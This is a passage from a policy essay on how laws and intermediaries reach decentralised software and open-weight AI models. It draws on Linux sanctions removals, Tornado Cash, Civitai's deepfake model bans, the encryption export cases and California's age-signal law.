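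Users of a network with many servers can move more easily than users of a single site. Unredacted runs a server for Matrix, a messaging network that works similarly to Mastodon. In *The UK Online Safety Act & age verification* (2026), it refuses to check ages and advises people to avoid the matrix.org server because it is based in Britain. People who use another server can still talk to those on matrix.org. A foreign server is not automatically outside the Act, since Ofcom applies it to services that people in Britain can use, but 4chan's experience shows how hard it can be to collect a fine abroad. If enough people took Unredacted's advice, users would move from the servers that are easiest to regulate to those that are hardest.

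### A model's publisher and the company that runs it

A company that only publishes an open-weight model is in much the same position as Mastodon GmbH is with servers run by other people. It cannot see how people use the model, so it could not meet a duty to monitor that use. But it can decide before release what the model will refuse to do and which tests to run, and it can publish safety filters with the weights. It could therefore meet a design duty that required these steps.

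A company that runs the model for customers is comparable to a server operator, whoever trained the model. If lawmakers follow the Online Safety Act's approach, the company will not be able to excuse a failure by blaming the model's publisher, just as Pornhub remains responsible for age checks that depend on Apple. Many developers both publish a model and sell access to it, so they would have the duties of a publisher and an operator, as Mastodon GmbH does on its own two servers.

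Publishers of open-weight models have more influence over operators' safeguards than Mastodon's developers do. A competent programmer can add a missing setting to Mastodon's code, but nobody can write a refusal directly into a file of weights. Operators can put filters around the model or fine-tune it, but this takes skill and money, so most will probably depend on the publisher's safeguards. That is a reason to ask more of publishers, though a weaker one where people run the model privately, since they can remove the safeguards.

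Withdrawing a model after release would resemble the ban on DeCSS more than the end of Yuzu. The weights need no upkeep, so a copy will work as well in five years as it does today, although newer models will have overtaken it. An order against the developer could stop the next version and make the current one harder to find, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

Copyright law's focus on purpose would protect most publishers, because a general-purpose model has many lawful uses. It would give less protection to someone who fine-tunes a model to produce illegal images and promotes it for that use. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability In Cox* (2026) predicts that the Cox ruling will have profound implications for online businesses and discusses what it means for AI companies. But the ruling concerned an internet provider and copyright,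 and legislators writing AI safety rules can make publishers liable for carelessness as well as bad intent.

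## Sanctions, hosting and payments as points of control

Governments and private claimants often go to intermediaries first, because a model hub can remove a file without knowing who uploaded it, and a card company can stop processing a website's payments without suing anyone. The record industry took this approach when it wrote to GitHub about youtube-dl. An intermediary is a chokepoint if its customers have few alternatives, it is legally based within the state's reach, and it has something to lose by refusing.

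Debian's mirrors fail the first condition because hundreds of servers hold the same files. 4chan fails the second for a British regulator, and an anonymous volunteer who runs a small archive may fail the third. A card processor usually meets all of them, and complying costs it only the fees from one customer. By the earlier comparison of costs, it should comply even when the chance of a penalty is tiny.

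### Linux and GitHub under American sanctions

American sanctions forbid people and companies in the United States to deal with anyone on a Treasury Department list. On 18 October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, announced that he had deleted several names from MAINTAINERS, the file that records who is responsible for each part of the kernel, citing only "various compliance requirements". The Insider's *11 Russians removed from Linux kernel software development project* gives the number as 11. *Russian Linux kernel maintainers blocked* (Saran, 2024) reports that he also said the developers could return if they provided sufficient documentation.

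Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, confirmed the following Wednesday that sanctions were the reason, according to The Insider's *I’m Finnish. Did you think I'd be supporting Russian aggression?* The project then published its lawyers' advice, which It's FOSS reproduces. Maintainers could not stay in the file if their company was on the Treasury's list, was subject to a sanctions programme, or was owned by a company on the list. Bottomley (2024), another kernel maintainer, told one of the removed developers that the developer's employer was on the list. He apologised and explained that all of Linux's infrastructure and many of its maintainers were in the United States. He hoped the Treasury would not also require the project to remove existing patches.

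The project acted on legal advice, with no known lawsuit or fine. The removed developers lost their say over the official kernel, which has no real substitute because almost every distribution builds on it. The sanctions controlled who held a position in the project, but the removed developers and their employers could still download, change and publish Linux.

GitHub, an American company that Microsoft owns, had obeyed sanctions in a similar way in July 2019, when it restricted accounts in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. Users there lost private repositories and paid services, in some cases before they could save their work, but they kept access to public open-source code. They could move to another host, though the best-known alternatives were American too. GitHub lobbied for an exception, and in January 2021 it announced that the Treasury had licensed it to restore full service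 in Iran. A company with lawyers and a reputation to protect can get a rule relaxed for its users, which a volunteer in Tehran could not have done alone.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a cryptocurrency mixer. It pools deposits from many people and pays them out to new addresses, so outsiders can't easily match deposits to withdrawals. It runs on smart contracts, which are programs on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change or stop the main contracts. The US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list on 8 August 2022, saying that people had used the mixer to launder more than $7 billion, including money stolen by North Korean hackers.

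GitHub promptly took down the code and suspended the accounts of several developers. Circle, which issues a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, froze its coins at the listed addresses. The contracts kept running because nobody could switch them off.

Later that month Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, posted the code on GitHub again with legal help from EFF. In September the Treasury explained that Americans could lawfully copy, publish and discuss the code as long as they made no forbidden transactions, and GitHub restored the original repositories. GitHub had therefore removed more than the sanctions required. Hosts have good reason to remove too much when a rule is unclear, because annoying some users is less serious than risking a federal penalty.

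Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts, because the law it relied on covers only property and nobody can own or control these programs. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list in March 2025. The ruling protects only software that its makers cannot control, so it would not have helped a company such as Civitai, which can delete any file on its site.

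It also did not end the cases against the developers. A Dutch court had convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison, and he appealed. In New York, a jury convicted Roman Storm in August 2025 of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business. According to *Tornado Cash Founder Roman Storm Knowingly Operated a Money Transmitting Business* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), the mixer moved more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds.

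The jury could not agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. In March 2026, prosecutors asked to retry Storm on both charges that October, according to The Block's *US prosecutors seek October 2026 retrial for Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm* (2026). The judge instead chose 26 April 2027, with Storm's motion for acquittal still undecided, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). The prosecutions may well deter developers more than the sanctions did, because a prison sentence, unlike the deletion of code, cannot be undone.

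### Payment pressure on Civitai

Civitai, an image-generation model hub, shows what private companies can do without any court. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models there tagged "Celebrity", almost all of them made to produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person. People had downloaded these models about 14.9 million times by the end of 2024. Wagner and Cetinic (2025) collected data on more than 230,000 Civitai models, so perhaps one in seven was a model of a real person, although the two teams counted differently.

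Most of the "Celebrity" models were LoRAs, a kind of adapter that someone with a powerful home computer can train in about 15 minutes from as few as 20 photographs. Hawkins and colleagues examined about 2,000 deepfake models more closely and found that 96% depicted women, at least one of whom had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Civitai's users could also offer bounties for work they wanted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found that most bounties were for LoRAs rather than single pictures. Buyers could reuse the LoRAs and share them.

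The people who uploaded deepfake models had little money at stake. Hawkins and colleagues estimate that tips for these models totaled roughly $1,500. Civitai itself depended on selling memberships and an on-site currency by credit card, which gave payment processors power over it.

In April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped creators from earning money on depictions of real people and made such depictions harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that the site lost its card processor anyway and had to stop taking cards on 23 May.

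The day before that deadline, Civitai announced in *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove all models and images based on real people, including innocuous ones. It said the removal was a condition for continuing talks with specialist payment companies. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, Civitai also partly attributed the decision to new laws in the United States and Europe, so payment pressure was not the only cause. President Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which criminalises publishing intimate images without consent, that same week.

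But Civitai's ban went further than the law. The Act covers images, and Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* noted that neither the United States nor Britain had explicitly banned distributing the tools that make them. An uploader whose harmless model was removed could not challenge a payment company's terms in court.

Tensor.Art, another hub, soon restricted pornographic and celebrity models too. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* concluded that the makers of these models were running out of easy places to host them. In July 2025 Civitai also blocked visitors from Britain, because it considered the Online Safety Act too burdensome for a company of its size. British users could get around the block with a VPN, but nobody could download a model from Civitai once the site had deleted it.

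### Where the removed models went

Civitai let uploaders briefly retrieve their files before deleting them, and other users had begun organising on Discord to copy whatever they could. By July, more than 5,000 of the banned models were on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Anyone could find them with a public search tool. Transformer found that a few accounts had uploaded much of the collection, and that it included a model for making sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager.

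An intermediary that meets every condition for a chokepoint still has no effect until someone puts pressure on it. Hugging Face's own rules prohibited this material, yet it was still on the site more than a week after 404 Media's story. When Transformer sent a list of links, Hugging Face removed some of the models but left the main uploaders' accounts open. It could have done more, since it has a legal seat, investors and a reputation to protect.

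Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, surveyed eight hubs up to May 2026 for image models that openly advertised a use the hubs prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947, most of them for sexual content. Of these, 8,318 were listed on CivArchive, a site that catalogues models from other hubs and publishes no content rules. Civitai had deleted 997 of the 8,318, but people could still get them through CivArchive.

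The counts measure different things, so they do not form a single trend.

| What was counted | Where | Date | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models tagged "Celebrity" | Civitai | December 2024 | 34,439 | Hawkins and colleagues |
| Deepfake versions of two popular model families | Hugging Face | December 2024 | Almost 200 | Hawkins and colleagues |
| Banned models that users uploaded again | Hugging Face | July 2025 | Over 5,000 | 404 Media |
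| Models advertised for depicting real people | Eight hubs | May 2026 | 935 | Wang and colleagues |
| Models for prohibited uses, deleted by Civitai but still available | CivArchive | May 2026 | 997 | Wang and colleagues |

Much of the fall from 34,439 to 935 probably comes from the survey's method. Wang and colleagues searched for a few telltale words and kept only models with a stated purpose, so they would have missed the many archived files that have no description. The survey still suggests that by 2026 few hubs displayed such models openly.

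### How much displacement undoes

The usual objection to this kind of pressure is displacement, meaning that the restricted activity moves to another place or channel. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this objection on finished images. A week after the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a service provider dropped MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, and the site closed on 5 May 2025. The study followed three other forums. For each, it combined data from sections on other kinds of pornography to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without the two events.

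Activity rose above the estimate on all three. One forum gained an average of 737 posts a week, and 4chan's request board gained about 3,300. On the third, posts labelled as AI-generated increased, but those labelled as fakes or celebrities did not change significantly.

These results show that the shocks did not suppress deepfakes on the other forums. They are weaker evidence that MrDeepfakes' users caused the increase. The first forum began to diverge from its estimate in March, before either event, and 4chan was recovering from an eleven-day outage. MrDeepfakes was also too small to account for the rise, since its 48,734 posts over seven years average about 134 a week, less than a fifth of the first forum's gain. A good part of the increase probably came from growing demand and better tools, and would have happened even if MrDeepfakes had stayed open.

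When a platform removes models, their use falls to roughly the share of former downloads that went to models somebody saved, multiplied by the share of users who find those models again. The 5,000 models on Hugging Face were about 15% of the number that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, but archivists presumably saved the popular ones first. If the saved models had accounted for 60% of downloads and half of the users found them again, 30% of the original use would remain. The 60% and the half are invented figures.

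No published count shows how often people downloaded the models after Civitai removed them. CivArchive's listings have far higher average download figures than Civitai's, but Wang and colleagues do not separate downloads made before a removal from later ones. The indirect evidence is thin. In the days after the ban was announced, Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, predicted that it would significantly hamper the making of nonconsensual pornography, at least for a time. But people were already getting such models from Hugging Face, where the few deepfake models had about 78,000 downloads a month in late 2024.

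Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, studied more than 280,000 posts from a 4chan community that makes sexual deepfakes. Mentions of models and other tools rose briefly in July and August 2025, which the researchers thought might reflect displacement from Civitai. Their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so the rise cannot be compared with levels before it. Only 3.7% of requests for images or tools got a reply that supplied them, but members also posted images unprompted more than 111,000 times, so the low rate does not by itself show that supply was tight.

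The community did have to work harder to get its tools. One member said that a respected maker of LoRAs shared them only by torrent, a way of passing files directly between users, because he was American. Others moved to Session, an encrypted messaging app, partly because they thought the law did not reach it. These channels are hard to police, but a casual user is much less likely to find them than a page on Civitai.

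Much of the displaced supply still depended on a few intermediaries. CivArchive, for example, hosts few files itself. Wang and colleagues traced its Hugging Face links to 3,820 files in 942 repositories, uploaded by only 424 accounts. Hugging Face could delete those files quickly, although the uploaders could start again elsewhere. The survey recommends that hubs share digital fingerprints of banned files, so that a model removed from one hub does not reappear on another.

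Removing models of named people would do less for victims who are not famous. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, estimated that 56% of the sexual deepfakes they collected from 4chan in early 2026 depicted people who were not celebrities. Current tools can make one from a single photograph, without a LoRA trained on that person. General-purpose sexual models also stayed available after Civitai's ban. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found over 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face by searching for words often associated with abusive material, though some of those words, such as "realistic", also have innocent uses.

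### Would a foundation fight a lawsuit?

The organizations that hold operating-system projects' money and trademarks are also points of control. A writer at OSNews listed several. Software in the Public Interest, in New York, handles donations for Arch Linux and Debian. The FreeBSD Foundation is in Colorado and the NetBSD Foundation is in Delaware. Fedora is part of Red Hat, which IBM owns. The writer doubted that projects would keep refusing to comply with age-verification rules once these organizations faced lawsuits.

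The Linux removals support that doubt, since the project complied without being sued. But foundations sometimes fight. In 2019 a patent company sued the GNOME Foundation, which supports a popular Linux desktop, over a photo program. GNOME turned down a settlement offer and raised about $150,000 from more than 4,000 donors, and a law firm represented it for free. In 2020 the company dropped the case and promised not to enforce its patents against any open-source software.

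GNOME's circumstances were favourable because its opponent was a private company that wanted money and could drop the claim, and nearly all of GNOME's supporters agreed that the claim was unjust. A foundation that defied sanctions would face the Treasury and possible criminal charges, and few donors would want to fund its defence. A lawsuit over age signals would fall between these two cases. Many supporters would contribute to the defence, but the directors could also end the case by asking developers to add one question to a setup form, which would cost much less than a trial.

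Debian's developers could still refuse, and continue under a new name if they lost the foundation's money and trademark. Most of the OpenOffice community switched to a new name in 2010, when Oracle owned the old one. They set up a foundation in Germany and called their version LibreOffice, which the major Linux distributions soon adopted. Debian's developers could probably do the same, but they would have to replace the donations and build public recognition of the new name. They might decide that avoiding an age question is not worth the trouble.

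## Court rulings and exemptions for open source

Changes to the rules, rather than final court rulings, ended the disputes over encryption exports and over California's age signals. Two professors sued over encryption exports, arguing that the controls violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and both persuaded appeals judges that source code counts as speech. Neither got a final ruling against the controls, because the Commerce Department exempted most open-source encryption while their cases were pending.

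### Bernstein's argument, step by step

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper and in source code that filled less than four printed pages. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish either of them, though it dropped its objection to the paper after he sued in 1995. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three appeal judges ruled for him. Their reasoning had five steps:

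1. Source code expresses ideas. People write it for other people to read, and cryptographers use it to set out a method exactly, much as mathematicians use equations.
2. Code also controls a computer once someone compiles it, but this practical use does not cancel the protection. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, spoken words would lose protection as soon as computers could obey them.
3. The export rules required a licence before publication, because posting code online counted as exporting it. This made them a prior restraint, which American courts regard as the most serious kind of restriction on speech.
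4. A licensing system for speech needs strong safeguards. The Supreme Court listed three in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and the censor must go to court and prove that suppression is justified.
5. The export rules failed at least the first two of these tests. Officials had 90 days to decide, but the deadline disappeared if they referred an application to the President, and no court could review a refusal. Officials also had almost unlimited discretion, since they only had to ask whether an export suited national security and foreign policy.

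The judges therefore held the licensing scheme unconstitutional, but they stressed that their ruling was narrow. They did not hold that all software is expressive, and they gave no opinion on object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. They acknowledged that the government might be able to stop a publication that would directly and immediately endanger the country, but the government had not claimed that Snuffle would.

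It also helped Bernstein that he had left a necessary component out of Snuffle. The code he submitted could not encrypt anything, so it was easier to see as an explanation than as a tool. The dissenting judge, Nelson, accepted that a professor might use code to explain an idea, but thought most people who obtained encryption code wanted it to work and had no interest in reading it. He would have required Bernstein to show that the rules violated Bernstein's own rights, instead of striking them down for everyone.

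The ruling lasted less than five months. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the case went back to Marilyn Patel, the district judge who had ruled for Bernstein. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. A government lawyer assured Patel that officials did not want an email every time a researcher changed an algorithm. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) explains that Patel relied on such promises and dismissed the case without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. Bernstein could return to court if the government threatened to enforce them against him.

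EFF, which represented Bernstein, calls the case a landmark victory. The case may well have helped to get the rules relaxed, but it is a weak precedent because the court withdrew its opinion, so no court has to follow it.

### What Junger won

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, obtained a ruling that still stands. He wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his computers and the law course. The Commerce Department told him its export controls covered four of the five programs he had submitted. It would let him export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but he might need a licence to export the same chapter in electronic form. A district judge upheld the rules, reasoning that encryption code was too functional to deserve protection.

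In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed the district court's decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people also cannot read.

The judges did let the government defend a restriction by pointing to what code does. The government must show that the restriction serves a substantial interest, that the harm is real and that the restriction would reduce it. National security can be a good enough reason. Because the government had just relaxed the export controls, the judges did not apply this test to them and sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new version. *Junger* therefore settles, for the four states the court covers, that source code is speech, but it leaves open whether the old licensing system was lawful.

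*Code as Speech* (Camp, 2001) notes that a third challenge, by the engineer Philip Karn, also went back to a lower court because the law had changed. The government avoided a final defeat in all three cases by relaxing the controls. A year after *Junger*, the judges in the DeCSS case also agreed that code can be speech, but they upheld the ban on that program because of what it did.

### The exemption of January 2000

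The White House announced the new policy in September 1999, four months after Bernstein won his appeal. Thomsen, Debian's lawyer, credited the gradual relaxation of the controls to years of lobbying by industry and public-interest groups, so the lawsuits were probably only one cause.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect on 14 January, let people export publicly available encryption source code without a review. Exporters had to send the bureau a copy of the code or its web address by the time of publication, and could do so by email. They didn't have to check who downloaded the code. Americans could also give technical help to foreigners working on it, which addressed one of FreeS/WAN's reasons for limiting American involvement.

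The January rule did not mention the compiled programs that most users install. Thomsen explained that an October 2000 revision extended the exemption to compiled programs that were free of charge. Anyone who sold a product containing the same program had to follow the stricter rules for commercial software, including a technical review.

These changes allowed Debian to bring its encryption back from the non-US server, but it had to fit the notices into its own procedures. The government had to receive a notice by the time a program became public. New packages waited in a queue on the American server before they entered the archive. If the public could not see that queue, placing a program there might require an export licence, because the exemption did not apply until the program was public. Thomsen also said that Debian could automate the notices, although the NSA wanted its copy on paper.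 People of any nationality could send them, and Debian did not need to send one if the program's original author already had.

### A duty that costs one email

Suppose, as an invented example, that sending a notice takes 15 minutes of someone's time, worth $10, and that the penalty for not sending it is $100,000. Complying is then cheaper than the expected penalty if the chance of enforcement is more than 1 in 10,000, so such a requirement can work even if the government hardly ever checks. The earlier workarounds were far more burdensome, because OpenBSD and FreeS/WAN had given up American contributions to their encryption code.

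The notice was also easier to accept than a licence because the government could not refuse it. Nobody had to change the software, so the notice gave people no reason to fork it. It placed no burden on mirrors or on users who later worked with the code. A project that disliked the rule had little to gain by moving abroad or taking a public stand.

It is harder to tell how well projects complied. EFF wrote that open-source publishers had gone nearly two decades without harassment under the export rules. This may be because they all sent their emails, or because officials never looked for the ones who didn't. The notices gave the government little beyond a list of addresses where anyone could already find the code. EFF agreed with readers who saw the requirement as an empty formality.

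The government later accepted most of that view. In March 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) ended the notice requirement for most public encryption code. Code that uses non-standard cryptography still requires notice. *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls, Reporting Requirements*, by the law firm Wiley, describes this category as generally covering proprietary or unpublished methods. The bureau expected the changes to cut the number of notification emails by 80%, according to JD Supra.

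The bureau has also removed public compiled versions of such programs from the export rules because, as Visual Compliance quotes it, no rule restricted making the software public and anyone could download it afterwards. The second reason resembles the argument that nobody can control an open-weight model after release. But the government had already decided to permit the release of the encryption software, so the bureau's reasoning does not show that a rule about whether to publish would be futile.

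### Who was in the room for the age laws

Open-source groups seem to have played little part in shaping California's age-signal law, AB 1043. When Governor Newsom signed it in October 2025, he asked the legislature to deal with objections from streaming services and video-game developers. Six months later, *AB 1856* (2026), from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarised the positions on a bill to amend the law. Children Now and Elevate California supported the bill, while the Motion Picture Association, Chamber of Progress and TechNet had objections. The summary did not mention the Open Source Initiative, SPI or any of the other foundations behind the affected operating systems.

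A single witness from a Linux distribution could have pointed out, before the law passed, how badly its definition of an operating system provider fitted volunteer projects. By 2026 open-source groups had begun to take part in policymaking elsewhere. The Open Source Initiative's *Engaging on Age Attestation Policy in Brazil* describes comments that the group sent to Brazil's data-protection agency, with help from GitHub and a Brazilian research centre. The group asked the agency to take account of volunteer development and decentralised governance.

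System76, a Linux computer maker, lobbied against the age laws in the United States. Colorado's bill, SB26-051, mattered especially to the company because it is based in Denver. A local employer has an advantage with state legislators over a scattered group of volunteers, but it is hard to know how much System76 influenced the final wording.

Colorado's exemption, unlike California's, requires that users be free to install modified versions. A company that puts Linux on a device that rejects modified software could therefore fail to qualify in Colorado even if it publishes all the source code. The requirement makes sense if the purpose is to protect software that users can change in practice.

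### When the open-source clause entered AB 1856

Buffy Wicks, who wrote AB 1043, introduced AB 1856 on 11 February 2026. CyberInsider (2026) reports that she did so after Linux developers and EFF raised concerns. The committee's analysis instead attributes the bill to the governor's request about streaming services and a wish to bring websites into the law. The analysis is better evidence because it comes from the legislature and reproduces the bill's text. On 21 April the bill still left AB 1043's definition of an operating system provider unchanged. MidnightBSD, one of the first projects to react publicly, announced its ban on Californians on 27 February, more than two weeks after Wicks introduced the bill.

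The April version might have helped some small projects in one way, by limiting the duty to operating systems with an account setup feature. A calculator program such as DB48X would probably have been exempt on that ground alone, but Ubuntu would not.

Legislators added the open-source clause within the next five weeks. EFF reports that they did so before the Assembly passed the bill on 28 May, by 68 votes to 1. Novaknown's *California’s ‘Linux Exemption’ May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) instead attributes the clause to an amendment of 21 August. That amendment probably just kept the clause, because EFF had already quoted it while the bill was on its way to the Senate. EFF credits the change to public pressure from the open-source community. EFF has an interest in believing this, but the timing supports it, since the protests came in March and the clause was added in April or May.

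The Senate passed the bill by 39 votes to 0 on 26 August, the Assembly agreed to the Senate's changes the next day by 69 to 0, and Newsom signed it on 10 September. The version that passed the Assembly in May would also have put duties on browsers and websites, which EFF opposed. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), has no separate duties for browser makers.

### How far the exemption reaches

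California's exemption covers anyone who distributes "an operating system or application" under an open-source licence. Novaknown points out that this wording exempts the distributor, not just the open-source product. Microsoft releases PowerToys, a set of Windows utilities, under such a licence, and Google does the same with most of Android's source code. Read literally, the clause could exempt Microsoft from the law's duties for Windows because it also publishes PowerToys.

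A court would probably reject this reading. Almost every large technology company, including Apple, publishes some open-source software, so read literally, the law would apply to almost no one. Legislators who wanted that result could have repealed the duty. But neither a court nor the attorney general has settled the question, and a company facing penalties for every affected child would have good reason to try the argument. Novaknown found no evidence that Microsoft or Google had asked for the wording.

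The clause may also be too narrow. It changes who counts as an operating system provider, but the law has separate duties for app developers and for "covered application stores", which distribute other people's programs. Debian's archive looks a lot like such a store. If it counts as one, it would have to request an age signal from the user's operating system provider and pass it on to developers who asked for it, but there may now be nobody who has to provide that signal on a Debian computer. CyberInsider notes that the law excludes components that people do not get as stand-alone apps, which should exempt many of the libraries in such archives.

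It is also unclear whether the exemption covers commercial products that contain open-source systems, as EFF warned in the spring. Valve's SteamOS is based on Arch Linux, but Valve distributes it with proprietary software that users may not freely copy or change. Valve could argue that the operating system itself qualifies, and the state could reply that Valve does not offer the whole package on open terms.

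California's legislators probably weakened their law only slightly by exempting Linux, because most children use phones and computers from large companies. An exemption for open-weight AI models would weaken a safety law more if those models could cause the same harm as the models the law still covered.

### Europe's lighter duties for stewards

Under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, open-source foundations that count as "open-source software stewards" have fewer duties than manufacturers and face no fines. The EU's AI Act has its own open-source exemption.

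Under the Act's reporting rules, which took effect on 11 September 2026, a manufacturer must send a warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Stewards must report such vulnerabilities only to the extent that they help develop the software. They must also report severe security incidents that affect systems they provide for its development.

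A foundation that only holds a project's money would therefore have little to report, while one that runs the servers where developers build a program would have to report a serious break-in. This is a much heavier burden on volunteers than the encryption email, which they could send at a convenient time before publication. An attack may happen on a holiday weekend, when nobody is on duty. But the report still requires only information that the steward has, and it does not depend on users keeping a safeguard installed.

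### Does the speech argument cover model weights?

The First Amendment restricts only American governments, so it would not help anyone against Brazilian or European rules. In the United States, a developer who needed a licence to publish a model's weights would probably try Bernstein's argument. The hardest part would be showing that weights express ideas, because programmers can read source code but nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights as an explanation of anything.

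Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of the legal risks of licensing AI models, also concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. *Bernstein* and *Junger* do little to undermine this view. The *Bernstein* judges expressly declined to decide whether the First Amendment protects object code, and weights resemble object code more than source code.

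Researchers do exchange weights to study how models work, much as cryptographers exchange programs, and a developer could point this out in reply. But most people who download a model want to use it, which is the objection Nelson raised to Bernstein's case. Some defenders of AI speech therefore rely on other arguments. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who wants lawsuits to establish that making, distributing and using advanced AI is protected expression. Ball thinks lawyers will have to go beyond the slogan that code is speech.

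Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, offers two such arguments. The first is that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, even if a machine wrote it. The second is that AI companies make editorial choices when they select training data and decide what a model should refuse, and the Supreme Court recently confirmed in *Moody v. NetChoice* that the Constitution protects editorial choices. An essay on the legal site Lawfare goes further and treats language models themselves as pure speech, which would require courts to apply their strictest test, though it concedes that the point is contestable.

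Barthold's arguments work best against a law that dictates what a model may output. They are less convincing against a rule on releasing weights, because people could still get the same answers from a company that runs the model. The *Bernstein* judges did hold that the availability of other ways to express an idea does not excuse a prior restraint, but a developer would first have to show that publishing the weights expresses an idea.

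Critics also dispute how far the First Amendment protects what models produce. Salib argues that an AI system's output has no protected speaker behind it, so it should get only the weaker protection that applies to tools such as loudspeakers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of a chatbot that names its favourite Beatle. The user and everyone at the chatbot's company might disagree with the choice, so it is hard to say whose opinion it expresses. But the essay accepts that some laws on AI systems and their weights could still be unconstitutional.

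Even if courts decided that weights are speech, the government could regulate them. The *Bernstein* judges objected to a system without firm deadlines, clear criteria or court review, and Congress could include all of these in a licensing law for AI models. Under *Junger*, a restriction could survive if the government proved that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment safeguards regardless. This seems sensible, because the safeguards would be a small burden on the government and could keep the law from being struck down if courts decided that weights are speech.

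The government could also try to use the national-security exception that the *Bernstein* judges mentioned. It would have to prove that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. That would be difficult for a general-purpose model, because the damage usually depends on what somebody later does with it. It would be easier for a model trained specifically to design weapons.

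A duty to notify the government of a release would be easier to defend than a licence requirement, because the developer would not have to wait for permission. But it could still be challenged. EFF thought there was a good argument that even the encryption notice requirement was unconstitutional, and Patel dismissed Bernstein's case without deciding whether it was.

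## How people who share and fine-tune models treat existing rules

A duty to test a model before releasing it, or to notify the government of the release, achieves little if the people who publish models ignore it. Nobody can yet observe how they would respond to such a duty, but they already have other rules to follow, mainly the licences of the models they build on and the content policies of the hubs where they upload. Researchers have measured how they respond to some of these rules.

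### Who supplies the downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence* uses a history of 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Hugging Face counted at most one download per user per model per day. The researchers dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which made up more than half of the 1.88 million on the site. The remaining 851,000 models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

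Downloads are an imperfect measure of use because some testing software repeatedly fetches the same old models without using them. To limit this distortion, the researchers' main analysis counts only downloads made within a year of a model's creation.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of model downloads, and the top 100 developers had over 90%. Concentration then fell as the share of unaffiliated users and small groups grew, but it began to rise again in 2025. Among models created in the year to August 2025, ten accounts supplied about 53% of downloads. The largest, lmstudio-community (16.4%), converts other developers' models into formats that run in a desktop program. The Chinese developer DeepSeek came second with 9.6%. Another of the ten, mlx-community, converts models for Apple computers.

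Many of the most-used derivatives thus come from people who repackage a model without trying to change its behavior. A regulator who wanted to reach most users of derivatives could start with a short list of accounts. Finding out which country's law applies to those accounts would be harder, since international and online groups accounted for 23.8% of downloads of these newer models.

### Licence labels without the licence

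Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow almost any use, but anyone who passes the work on must include the licence text and keep the copyright notices. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked how often the text and notices were available to pass on. They started with 1.92 million models on Hugging Face and kept those that had at least one "like" and a training dataset declared by the model itself or by one it descends from. They then searched GitHub for Python programs that load these models, and found 124,278 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 28,724 of these chains, all three were labelled with a permissive licence.

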